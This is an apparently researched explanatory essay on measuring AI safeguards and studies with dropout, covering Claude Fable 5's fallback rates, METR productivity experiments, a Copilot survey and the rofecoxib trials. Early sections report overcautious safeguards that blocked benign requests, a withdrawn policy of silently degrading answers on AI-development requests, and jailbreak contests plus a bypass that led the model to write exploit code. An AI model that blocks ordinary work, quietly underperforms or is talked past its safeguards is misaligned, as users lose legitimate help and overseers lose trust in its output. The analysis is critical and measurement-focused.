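The meaning of "no fallback" also depended on the product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 explains that the web, desktop and mobile apps switched to Opus automatically, while the Messages API for developers blocked the request by default and returned a reason. A session with a blocked request but no switch arguably had no fallback. Anthropic may still have counted it as a fallback, since the announcement also says that the safeguards "trigger" in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic doesn't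 explain how it treated such cases.

The count would have completely missed one safeguard, which covered requests to help develop advanced AI models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes a passage from the original system card stating that Fable 5 would stay in use for those requests but become less effective, and that the user would not be told. Ready, who runs a small software company, objected that a developer who got a poor answer could not know whether the model was confused or Anthropic had weakened it. According to Ready, Anthropic put the share of developers affected at 0.03%.

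Other researchers and developers objected, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic withdrew the policy within a day or so. Willison (2026) quotes the company's apology, in which it called the hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The change would have raised the fallback rate slightly, even if users' requests stayed the same.

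Anthropic's pre-launch tests would not have revealed how often harmless requests caused a fallback either. The system card reports a test in which Fable 5, with its classifiers active, refused 0.01% of harmless but sensitive requests through the API, and 0.49% with the instructions Anthropic uses in its own app. A user whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 gets an answer rather than a refusal, so the test would normally count a false alarm as a success if that answer was helpful.

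### What wider use showed

Complaints began almost immediately. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello'* (2026) describes a bug report from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. Famulare wrote that Fable 5 switched to Opus on the first message of "essentially every session on my account", including one that contained only a greeting. Silicon Canals reported that the model could not answer a basic question about infectious proteins, what a prion is, without switching. It also quoted Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, as saying that the safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

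Programmers had similar trouble. According to it-daily's *False Positives*, words such as "security", "vulnerable", "unsafe" and "hook" in a project could trigger the safeguards. This seemed to most affect people writing low-level code, who use these terms routinely. For example, "unsafe" is a keyword in the programming language Rust.

None of this disproves Anthropic's figure, since people whose sessions went smoothly had no reason to file a bug report. The Register pointed out that Claude has an estimated 18 to 30 million users, so even 0.1% of them would be 18,000 to 30,000 people, enough to produce a lot of complaints.

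The complaints do show that an average can obscure differences between users. A rate of 5% could mean that everyone gets a fallback in one session out of 20, or that 5% of people get one in every session and everyone else never does. Famulare's report suggests that the second was closer to the truth, at least for some accounts. A developer deciding whether the safeguards were tolerable would need to know which it was, and could find out by counting how many users had a fallback in most of their sessions.

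The launch figure also became outdated quickly, as Anthropic changed the safeguards several times over the summer.

| Date in 2026 | What changed | Probable effect on the fallback rate |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch, with almost all biology questions blocked | Anthropic's figure is under 5% |
| June 11 | Hidden limits on AI-development requests become visible fallbacks | Slightly higher |
| June 12 | Anthropic suspends the model | No sessions |
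| July 1 | The model returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | Higher, especially for programmers |
| August 7 | Anthropic narrows the biology classifier | Lower |
| September 1 | Anthropic introduces new models and safeguards | Lower |

The August change is the most informative. Anthropic said the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85% in its tests. It also said the classifier would still generally catch harmful requests and professional research with dangerous applications, such as virology and toxicology. If so, most of the biology fallbacks before August came from questions Anthropic was willing to answer once it had a more precise classifier. The 85% applies only to biology, so the overall rate fell by less. If half of all fallbacks had been about biology, for example, the total would have dropped by about 42%.

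In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, though its safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, a less restricted model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the current version's safeguards still send many cybersecurity and biology questions to weaker models.

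The users were changing along with the safeguards. At launch, subscribers could use Fable 5 at no extra cost. After July 7 they had to buy usage credits, so a rate from late July would reflect users willing to pay more. Anthropic also has a verification program that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. Each biologist who moves to it removes many fallbacks from Fable's statistics. Attrition may have lowered the rate too. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude.

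Anthropic could publish a clearer figure. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days for safety purposes, which include reducing false alarms. That should be enough time to calculate the fallback rate by product, subject and user, and to publish the results with dates before deleting the records.

### The Amazon report

The June suspension resulted from export controls, not false alarms. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had bypassed the safeguards and gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted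 the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Anthropic considered the bypass minor. It tested several weaker models, including some from other companies, and found they could identify the same vulnerabilities. Its new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. This increase in false alarms is another reason to be careful with a single rate from launch day.

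Amazon was a Glasswing partner, so this case is evidence that vetted organizations can find serious problems. They employ skilled people, some of whom enjoy looking for flaws. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with privileged access, also tested the model before launch. Within hours it found a way to get answers to single questions about cyberattacks, and after about two more days it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack.

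Still, Amazon's researchers found a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview since April, but it had no blocking safeguards to test. The evidence on Fable 5's safeguards came from other sources, including a contest that paid cash for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's restrictions. According to the system card, members of the public attacked an older model with similar safeguards in one version of the contest, and a smaller group of verified people attacked Fable 5 in the other.

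| | Public contest | Private contest |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Fable 5 |
| Attempts | About 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Jailbreaks for a single task | 2 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks for most or all tasks | 0 | 0 |

The zero in the private contest is much weaker evidence than it looks. If Fable 5 had been as easy to break as the older model, 2,000 attempts would have produced 0.04 successes on average, and the chance of seeing none would have been 96%. If it had been ten times easier to break, that chance would still have been 67%. These calculations assume that attempts in both contests took about the same skill and effort, which may not be true.

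Anthropic acknowledged that the need to verify participants and the short duration of the private contest had limited the number of attempts on Fable 5. Participants in both contests also could not use the API, which would have let them automate their attacks, or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. An admission rule can therefore weaken a test of safeguards by admitting too few people, even when everyone it admits is trying to break the safeguards.

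### Twenty approved companies

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 for government-approved partners started on June 26, while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reported that around 20 companies had access. OpenAI had not wanted such a strict limit. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said that the company was acting at the government's request and that this kind of process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI planned to open the models to the public within weeks.

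The announcement says the preview would help test whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether legitimate users could "complete normal work reliably and efficiently". The companies could provide good evidence on the second question. OpenAI's safeguards sometimes paused an answer while a larger model reviewed it, and a team using the system all day would soon notice if this happened too often. Companies can also complain to their account managers, so OpenAI would probably hear about the problem faster than from the public.

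Twenty companies is a small sample. Employees of one company tend to do similar work with similar tools, so thousands of sessions from one company may reveal little more than a few dozen would. If a safeguard disrupts the work of one company in 20, a random sample of 20 companies would miss the problem about 36% of the time. If it disrupts one company in 100, the sample would miss it about 82% of the time. The approved companies were also not a random sample, and they probably included few small firms and no students working alone.

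The preview could provide almost no evidence about deliberate misuse. A company that the government has approved by name has a lot to lose from attacking someone with the model, and knows that OpenAI is watching. No misuse among the 20 companies would therefore be the expected result whether the safeguards were excellent or useless. An employee might misuse the model, or a criminal might steal a company's login, but such cases would be too rare among 20 companies to estimate a rate.

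OpenAI had other sources for this evidence besides the preview. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to have its own models search for jailbreaks, and it hired outside experts to keep looking during the preview. It was sensible not to leave this work to ordinary users, since they and attackers reveal different faults. OpenAI can't use these searches to estimate how many members of the public will attack the system, but it can get some idea of how hard they would have to try to succeed.

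### The case for limited release

Developers can reply that they limit access mainly to prevent harm, and that any evidence they gather is a secondary benefit. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it thought a general release would help attackers before defenders had fixed their software. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) makes a similar case. OpenAI gave its most permissive security model to a small set of closely monitored partners, and expected to widen access as it got better at verifying users and detecting misuse. Admitting a representative sample of the public would have defeated the purpose of both programs, because the sample would have included some attackers.

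This seems right as a defense of the programs. It also makes Anthropic's decision not to publish a misuse rate in May look reasonable, since the rate would have meant little. But it doesn't support using a restricted group's rate to reassure people about a wider release. Jang gave the 0.05% figure in the same post that announced DALL·E 2 was opening to the waitlist, so readers could easily take it as a forecast.

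Developers also continue to ban people after launch, so the fair comparison is between early access and open access with enforcement. OpenAI required everyone on the DALL·E 2 waitlist to follow its content policy, and for GPT-5.6 it reviewed whole accounts as well as single conversations to find people who repeatedly tried to misuse the model.

However, bans may work less well at a larger scale. By May 18, 2022, users had made about 3 million images with DALL·E 2, so reviewers had fewer than 1,500 flagged images to check over several weeks. At 2 million images a day, the same rate could produce up to 1,000 flagged images daily. OpenAI would have needed many more reviewers or had to leave more decisions to software, and either change could affect how many violators it caught and how quickly.

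## Participants who leave or refuse in two studies of AI at work

Developers who run early-access programs rarely report how many people left or why. Two studies of AI at work are useful here, though neither is about safety, because the researchers recorded who dropped out, refused or held something back, and considered how this affected their results. One study measures how quickly programmers work, and the other measures office workers' opinions of an AI assistant.

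### A coin flip for each task

The first study, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), tested whether AI tools made experienced programmers faster. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran the study and paid 16 developers $150 an hour to take part. They had spent an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help improve.

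Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer was free to use any AI tool or had to work without generative AI. Developers reported their own hours and usually recorded their screens, which let METR check for cheating.

Because METR randomized tasks and not people, each developer worked under both conditions. To allow for some tasks being harder than others, METR fitted this equation to the 246 completed tasks:

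log(actual time) = a + b × (AI allowed) + d × log(forecast time without AI)

"AI allowed" is 1 or 0, and the percentage change in time due to AI is e^b − 1. On a simple average, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the AI group happened to have slightly harder tasks. After adjustment for difficulty, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

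Developers left few tasks unfinished. They failed to finish seven without AI and six with it, and deliberately dropped 24 others, usually because the task was too hard, no longer mattered or had been done by someone else. Among developers who finished everything they had committed to, tasks took 21% longer with AI, close to the main result. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI and 110 without. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so the split is weak evidence that developers were avoiding work without AI.

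A clearer warning came after the study ended, when one developer told METR that they probably wouldn't join another round because they didn't want to do half their work without AI.

### Refusals, withheld tasks and lower pay

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools and the same random assignment. It had data from 57 developers on more than 800 tasks. Ten came from the original 16, and the other 47 were new and worked on a wider range of projects, some smaller and less mature. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, where they explained why they no longer trusted the method.

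| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original group | 16 | 19% longer | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% shorter | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new recruits | 47 | 4% shorter | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so either group may have gained nothing. The difference between 18% and 4% could also easily be due to chance. But in its February 2026 update, METR is more concerned about the developers and tasks missing from the data.

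Some developers refused to take part. Over 2025, more programmers began using AI agents that write and test code largely on their own, and a growing share told METR they were unwilling to do half their work without AI. METR doesn't say in its update how many refused, so readers can't work out what proportion of the invited developers are missing.

Others took part but withheld some tasks. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One admitted to "heavily biased sampling", avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

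METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. Suppose a developer values an hour at $150 and has two tasks that each take 10 hours without AI and five with it. Outside the study, the two tasks take 10 hours in total. In the study, they take 15 on average, because the developer can't use AI on a task if the coin flip rules it out, and that happens for one task in two. At $50 an hour METR pays $750 for the 15 hours, which is just enough to make up for the five extra hours. At $150 an hour it pays $2,250 for the same work.

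Another developer might expect AI to cut each task only from 10 hours to nine. Taking part would add an hour of work, worth $150, but pay $950 even at the lower rate. The pay cut therefore gives developers a reason to leave if they expect AI to more than halve their time, while those who doubt its value still gain by staying.

Finally, some developers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip had barred them from using AI on it, and one finished none of these tasks. METR considered this less serious than the refusals and withheld tasks, and it may be right about the amount of data lost. But these tasks are lost after randomization, so the two groups of finished tasks no longer match. Refusals and withheld tasks come before randomization and still leave a fair comparison for the work that people did submit, as in the heart-drug trials with run-ins.

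Abandoned tasks can hide or even reverse the measured benefit of AI. Suppose each group has 10 tasks, five that take two hours without AI and five that take six. AI saves a quarter of the time on every task, so the averages are four hours without AI and three with it. If developers abandon two of the six-hour tasks in the group without AI, the average there falls to 3.5 hours and AI appears to save only 14%. If they abandon four, the average is 2.67 hours and AI appears to slow people down by about 12%. Adjusting for forecast difficulty would correct this if developers had known in advance which tasks were long, but not if they abandoned tasks that turned out harder than they expected.

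METR also had trouble measuring time. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken.

### Why METR thinks the results are too low

METR suspects that its missing data make AI look less useful than it is, the reverse of the usual worry about early-access programs. The missing developers were the most enthusiastic about AI, and the missing tasks were the ones where developers expected it to help most. If those expectations were right, including the missing data would raise the estimated saving, so METR considers its figures a likely lower bound. It also thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which would limit the error.

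The argument depends on whether developers can tell where AI will help. The first experiment gives some reason to doubt that they can, since they expected AI to save them a lot of time and it slowed them down. However, they were better at ranking their tasks. They weren't slowed down on tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, and they were slowed down most where they expected the least benefit. This supports METR's view of the direction of the bias, but is little help in estimating its size.

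An outside analysis of the later data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), points to the same conclusion. TFD found a time saving of 6% across the whole sample. The saving was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. TFD tried several ways of dividing the tasks and picked one that gave a large difference, so the true gap may be smaller. The estimated saving also varied by developer, reaching 25% for the one who gained most.

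TFD then roughly estimates what the result would be if no developers or tasks were missing. It assumes that half of all developers and half of all tasks are absent, that the absent developers gain as much as the best one observed, and that the absent tasks benefit as much as those with high forecasts. The estimated saving is about 20%. TFD states that the method can't truly correct for selection and is deliberately biased towards high values.

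Assuming that half the tasks are missing is hard to justify, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and each may have withheld only a few. But the overall saving could still exceed 20%. The developer with the 20-hour tasks expected AI to save 90% of the time on them. If such tasks made up a quarter of everyone's work, measured in hours without AI, and the rest showed the observed 6%, the overall saving would be 27%. The experiment has no data on the withheld tasks with which to rule this out.

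Data from ordinary use can have the opposite bias. METR's May 2026 note on task substitution discusses an estimate, based on chatbot transcripts, that using Claude cuts the time for a task by 80%. METR thinks the productivity gain calculated from this figure is probably too high, because the saving applies to the specific requests people made to Claude. People presumably bring a chatbot the work it does well, so the transcripts contain too many of the tasks where AI helps most, which are underrepresented in the experiment.

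### What the ten returning developers can show

A same-cohort comparison compares two periods or two systems using one fixed set of people. Its main strength is that a change in who takes part can't explain the result. If METR had compared its 57 later developers with the original 16, the result would have combined the effects of better tools with those of different people and projects. Comparing only the ten developers who returned avoids most of this problem.

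The change for them looks substantial, from 19% longer with AI to 18% shorter. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that chance alone would produce a shift this large about 2% of the time, if the two estimates are treated as independent.

The 19% slowdown is an average for all 16 original developers, and METR's update gives no separate early figure for the ten who returned. Suppose AI had originally slowed those ten by 5% and the other six by 42%. The average would still be 19%, but the ten would have improved by 23 percentage points instead of 37. If the six who didn't return were instead the ones AI had helped most, the ten would have started with a slowdown of more than 19% and improved by more than 37 points. METR has released both datasets, so someone could calculate the original slowdown for the ten if the records allow them to match the developers.

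Even with that figure, the ten would be people who chose to return. One original developer told METR they were "torn" about taking part again because they liked using AI so much. Anyone who liked it a little more may have refused. A same-cohort comparison shows what changed for those who stayed, so a researcher who applies the result to everyone has to assume that the leavers would have changed by the same amount. The same check on the invented program with monthly bans was also limited, since it couldn't predict how often new users would break the rules.

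Studying the same developers twice doesn't ensure that their tasks are comparable either. Those who returned could withhold tasks like anyone else, and they were earning a third of their former pay, so their second set of tasks may have been quite different from the first.

People also change as they use AI. The essay *cyborg evals* argues that engineers working without AI today are significantly slower than engineers were before these tools existed. Becker and colleagues had raised the possibility in 2025 that programmers who rely on AI might lose some of their skill at working without it. If so, AI can appear to save more time only because people have become slower without it.

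Suppose a task took someone 100 minutes without AI in early 2025 and 119 with it. By the end of the year the same person, now out of practice, needs 120 minutes without AI and 98 with it. The experiment would correctly measure a saving of about 18%, but the saving is only 2% compared with the original 100 minutes. An employer deciding whether to take the tools away needs the 18% figure, while someone asking how much more software the world now produces because of AI needs something closer to the 2% figure.

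Safety programs have a version of this problem. Early users may learn which phrases trigger a safeguard and stop using them, so blocked requests in a fixed cohort can fall even if the safeguard never changes. A developer could check by randomly giving some members of the cohort the old version of the system and others the new one during the same month. The two groups would then have equal experience on average, so any difference between them would come from the system. It would also help to define the cohort as everyone present at the start, not just those who stayed, and to report what happened to those who left.

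### Experiments that people will agree to join

METR's February update lists several possible replacements for the design. More people might accept the rules if the experiments were shorter, more intensive and better paid. Giving everyone the same fixed task would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but would make the experiment less realistic. METR could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person used AI for everything or for nothing. This would reduce task selection, but half the participants would have to give up AI entirely, so METR expects that even more people would refuse. The experiment would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

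The other options don't require anyone to work without AI. METR plans to build more tests of what agents can do by themselves, study records of ordinary use and improve its questionnaires. According to METR's list of research notes, Amy Deng had already examined 5,305 transcripts from its technical staff to see whether the transcripts could be used to put an upper limit on the gains from coding agents.

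In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The typical respondent thought AI had made their work three times as fast and 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how the question about value was worded. Respondents didn't have to give up AI to take part, but only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and METR warns of significant selection bias. People who are excited about AI may well be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it. METR's own staff, who knew that earlier participants had overestimated their gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR hopes to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they later report. As with other same-cohort comparisons, the results could be biased by who answers twice.

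The most promising result so far comes from METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), a pilot in which every participant used AI to do the same job, making a program for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The Fable 5 users took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 users reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

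Giving both groups a capable model removes the main reason people gave for refusing. The design also removes any choice over tasks. But because it compares two models, it can't answer METR's original question of how much AI helps compared with no AI. The result also comes from a single task, making code run faster, which may suit AI unusually well. Still, this is the right comparison for deciding whether a new model is a big step up from an old one, and the METR researchers didn't need to find anyone willing to work without AI.

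### The transport department's missing surveys

Most organizations that try out an AI tool give it to some employees without randomizing, and ask them about it before and after. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) examines a trial of this kind at the North Carolina Department of Transportation. In 2025 the department gave 175 of its about 11,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs, for eight weeks.

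All 175 had to complete a survey before they got access. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how useful and easy to use they expected Copilot to be, their intention to use it and their trust in it. In the last week, 133 completed a second survey and 42 (24%) didn't. Shoghli and colleagues also excluded nine people who had given the same answer to every question in one of the surveys, leaving 124.

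They then checked whether the 42 had differed from the 133 at the start, which many studies don't bother to do.

| Opinion before using Copilot | Answered both surveys (133) | Answered only the first (42) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.82 | 3.97 | 0.31 |
| Ease of use | 3.57 | 3.68 | 0.46 |
| Intention to use | 3.76 | 3.71 | 0.44 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.33 | 0.37 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Shoghli and colleagues concluded that attrition was "largely random rather than systematic", but the table doesn't support such a strong conclusion.

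The test can miss a fairly large difference, partly because one group had only 42 people. A rough 95% interval for the gap in expected usefulness runs from 0.37 points higher among the people who left to 0.07 points lower. The study's main effect was a 0.23-point fall in the average usefulness rating during the pilot among those who stayed. The test therefore can't exclude a starting difference larger than that effect.

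The other problem is that everyone answered the first survey before using Copilot, and a much bigger sample wouldn't solve it. Two employees might both rate Copilot's expected usefulness at 4. One uses it to summarize emails, likes it and fills in the second survey. The other tries it on spreadsheets, gets poor results, gives up in the third week and ignores the survey. Their starting scores are identical, so the test finds no difference between them, even though the second employee left because of a bad experience. The invented survey of dissatisfied users has the same error.

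This is plausible, since some of the employees who did answer complained about Copilot's abilities in Excel and about recurring errors. Opinions also changed a lot during the eight weeks. Shoghli and colleagues sorted the 124 people into three groups by their first answers. Of the 19 most enthusiastic, 13 (68%) had become less so by the end, while 14 of the 35 skeptics (40%) had become more positive about Copilot. Some of this change is probably noise, since people who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones the next time. But if starting opinions were such a poor guide to the final opinions of people who stayed, we can't use them to infer much about what happened to the people who left.

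The 42 missing people probably wouldn't have cancelled the fall in perceived usefulness. To do so, they would have had to raise their ratings by an average of about 0.68 points, from 3.97 to 4.65, while their colleagues were lowering theirs. The finding on intention to use Copilot is much less certain. Intention rose by 0.08 points among the 124 remaining participants, which wasn't significant, and a fall of only a quarter of a point among the missing people would have cancelled that rise. A larger fall would have produced an overall decline. People who have stopped using a tool are also likely to say they don't plan to use it.

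Weighting the remaining answers to make up for dropout wouldn't help much if the weights used only the first survey, because that survey can't show how opinions changed afterwards. The researchers needed information from between the two surveys. Even a one-question check-in every fortnight would have shown whether people's opinions were getting worse before they stopped responding.

Usage logs would also have helped. Some of the 42 may have used Copilot happily every day and ignored the last survey, while others may have abandoned it in the first week. Shoghli and colleagues recommend that future studies link survey answers to records of use. An AI developer running its own early-access program normally has those records, so it can at least see which missing respondents had stopped using the system and ask a few of them why.

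## Rofecoxib and the harms that came after patients stopped

The North Carolina survey did not follow employees after they stopped using Copilot. Doctors in a drug trial can keep following a patient who stops taking the pills, but investigators in trials of the painkiller rofecoxib often ignored anything that happened more than 14 days after the last dose.

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004, and more than 80 million people took it, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. The paper suggests that the drug may have caused 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events. This estimate applies the excess risk from a three-year trial to everyone who took the drug, so it is too high if short courses did less harm. Whether short courses appear less harmful depends partly on when the investigators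 stopped counting these events.

### Two ways of counting

An on-treatment analysis counts events only while a person is taking the drug and, usually, for a few days or weeks after they stop. An intention-to-treat analysis keeps everyone in their original assigned group and counts their events until the trial ends, whether or not they kept taking the pills.

Suppose investigators assign 1,000 people to a drug and 1,000 to a placebo and follow them all for a year. Some people stop early, so the drug group spends 800 person-years on the pills and the placebo group 900.

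| | Drug | Placebo | Drug rate ÷ placebo rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks while taking the pills | 20 | 14 | |
| Heart attacks after stopping | 10 | 2 | |
| On-treatment rate per 100 person-years | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Intention-to-treat rate per 100 person-years | 3.0 | 1.6 | 1.9 |

The on-treatment analysis leaves out 10 heart attacks in the drug group but only two in the placebo group. The drug may do lasting damage, such as narrowing an artery that blocks months later. It may also cause a warning sign first. For example, a patient gets chest pains, the doctor stops the pills, and the patient has a heart attack five weeks later, too late for the analysis to include it. This problem is called informative censoring, and bans also create it in an AI program.

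Randomization protects only the intention-to-treat comparison. People quit after being randomized, just as METR's developers abandoned tasks after the coin flip, so those still taking the drug in month ten may differ from those still taking the placebo.

### The APPROVe trial

Merck withdrew rofecoxib because of APPROVe, a trial it had funded to find out whether the drug prevented bowel polyps from coming back. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reported the trial's heart and stroke results. The investigators randomized 2,586 patients at 108 centers in 29 countries to take 25 mg of rofecoxib a day or a placebo for three years. Before randomization, patients took a placebo for six weeks, and only those who took at least 80% of their tablets could continue.

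An outside committee, which didn't know who was taking what, reviewed each possible thrombotic event, meaning one caused by a blood clot.

| | Rofecoxib (1,287 patients) | Placebo (1,299 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a confirmed thrombotic event | 46 | 26 |
| Patients with a heart attack | 21 | 9 |
| Patients with an ischemic stroke (caused by a blocked artery) | 11 | 6 |
| Patients who stopped treatment early | 410 | 319 |
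| Patients who stopped because of a medical problem or abnormal test | 224 | 154 |

Allowing for time on treatment, the risk of a thrombotic event was 1.92 times as high with rofecoxib (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.11). The trial's safety board recommended stopping it about two months early, and Merck took the drug off the market in September 2004.

These counts include events up to 14 days after a patient's last dose. A short window is reasonable if a drug leaves the body within days and does no lasting damage, since later events would then have other causes. But 729 people, 28% of the trial, stopped early, and the counts leave out anything that happened to them after those 14 days. More of them had been taking rofecoxib than placebo, and they had often stopped because of a medical problem. High blood pressure, a well-known cause of strokes, led 25 people to stop taking rofecoxib and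 seven to stop taking the placebo.

Bresalier and colleagues checked whether blood pressure explained the extra clots and found little sign that it did. Their check had the same 14-day limit, so it couldn't show what happened later to people who quit because of their blood pressure.

### The claim that the first 18 months were safe

Bresalier and colleagues also reported that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. In the first 18 months, 22 rofecoxib patients and 20 placebo patients had confirmed events. After that, the numbers were 24 and 6.

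The claim was useful to Merck in court. Prakash (2006) reported in *Medical Journal Issues Vioxx Study Correction* that thousands of people were suing the company, which argued that short-term use was safe.

The original figures were already weak evidence that the risk rose only after 18 months. For the first 18 months, the confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.64 to 2.15. That range includes the 1.92 found for the whole trial, so the data were compatible with a near doubling of risk from the start. Much of the later gap also came from the placebo group, where the event rate fell from 1.13 to 0.38 per 100 patient-years, while the rofecoxib rate rose only from 1.33 to 1.71. Rofecoxib can't have caused the fall in the placebo group, which may have been due to chance.

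The main statistical support was a test of whether the relative risk had stayed constant over time. The trial's plan called for the test to use the logarithm of time, but the analysis used ordinary time. Errors and Omissions' *A big Vioxx "oops" from the New England Journal of Medicine* (2006) quotes the correction that *The New England Journal of Medicine* published in June 2006. The correct test gave a p-value of 0.07 instead of 0.01, so the change in risk was no longer statistically significant, and the journal deleted the statements about 18 months. Merck had found the mistake itself while reviewing later data, according to The Pharma Letter's *Merck & Co corrects APPROVe trial analysis*.

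The correction removed the evidence for a delay, but a p-value of 0.07 doesn't show that the risk began on the first day. The journal's editor, Jeffrey Drazen, seems to have claimed too much when he told CBS News that the actual harm occurred much earlier. Reuters quoted him as saying, more cautiously, that it wasn't possible to tell when the risk went up.

The 14-day rule was a separate problem, and correcting the test didn't fix it. If someone took rofecoxib for three months, quit, and had a heart attack in month five, the original graph omitted the heart attack. Because the rule removes events from the early part of the trial, it can make a harm seem to start later than it did. When the investigators added events from after the 14 days, the lines for the two groups began to separate at about four months, according to HealthDay's *Journal Corrects Vioxx Article to Reflect Short Term Heart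 Risk*. The early difference was not statistically significant.

The journal also published *Time-to-event analyses for long-term treatments*, an analysis by its statistical consultant, Lagakos (2006). He concluded that the data could not show that taking rofecoxib for less than 18 months was safe (NEJM, 2006), which undercut Merck's argument.

### A year of further follow-up

After the trial stopped, the investigators tried to follow all participants for at least another year. Merck (2006) announced that the first results, released in May 2006, showed no statistically significant increase in risk among former rofecoxib patients, but Michigan Public's *Study* (2006) reported from the same results that the risk lasted for up to a year after patients stopped taking the drug.

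The Los Angeles Times' *Merck Touts New Vioxx Study* reports only 44 events, 28 among former rofecoxib patients and 16 among former placebo patients. If the drug had no lasting effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. This is weak evidence of lasting harm, and even weaker evidence of safety, because the rofecoxib group had 1.75 times as many events, close to the ratio during treatment. Merck's general counsel nonetheless said the data provided no valid basis for claims by people who fell ill after stopping the drug.

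*Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron and colleagues, 2008) reported the final results. It focused on a combined outcome: a nonfatal heart attack or stroke, or death from cardiovascular disease, bleeding or an unknown cause. The 2005 article had reported the same outcome with the 14-day limit.

| Events counted | Rofecoxib | Placebo | Extra events on rofecoxib | Relative risk |
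|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 14 days after the last dose | 34 | 18 | 16 | 2.06 |
| Including extended follow-up | 59 | 34 | 25 | 1.79 |

Counting events over a longer period raised the number of extra events by more than half, even though the relative risk fell. Both changes make sense if the extra risk continued after people stopped taking rofecoxib but became smaller. Baron and colleagues found that the relative risk didn't change much over time, and considered the data compatible with a risk that began early and lasted for a year after people stopped.

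The extra cardiovascular follow-up covered only 84% of participants. MDedge's *Merck Trial Confirms Vioxx's CV Toxicity* gives the numbers followed, which leave about 213 people missing from the rofecoxib group and 207 from the placebo group. To cancel the difference between the groups, the missing placebo patients would need to have had 25 more events than the missing rofecoxib patients. At least 12% of the missing placebo patients would then have had an event, compared with the 2.6% of the whole placebo group known to have had one. The missing data are therefore very unlikely to explain the harm, though its exact size and timing remain uncertain.

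### Deaths in the dementia trials

Merck had also tested rofecoxib as a way to prevent or slow Alzheimer's disease. In *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, Psaty and Kronmal (2008) used documents from lawsuits to compare what Merck knew about deaths in these trials with what it reported. Kronmal had been a paid expert for people suing Merck, and Psaty had testified at a Senate hearing on Vioxx, so neither was neutral. But most of the figures come from Merck's own records.

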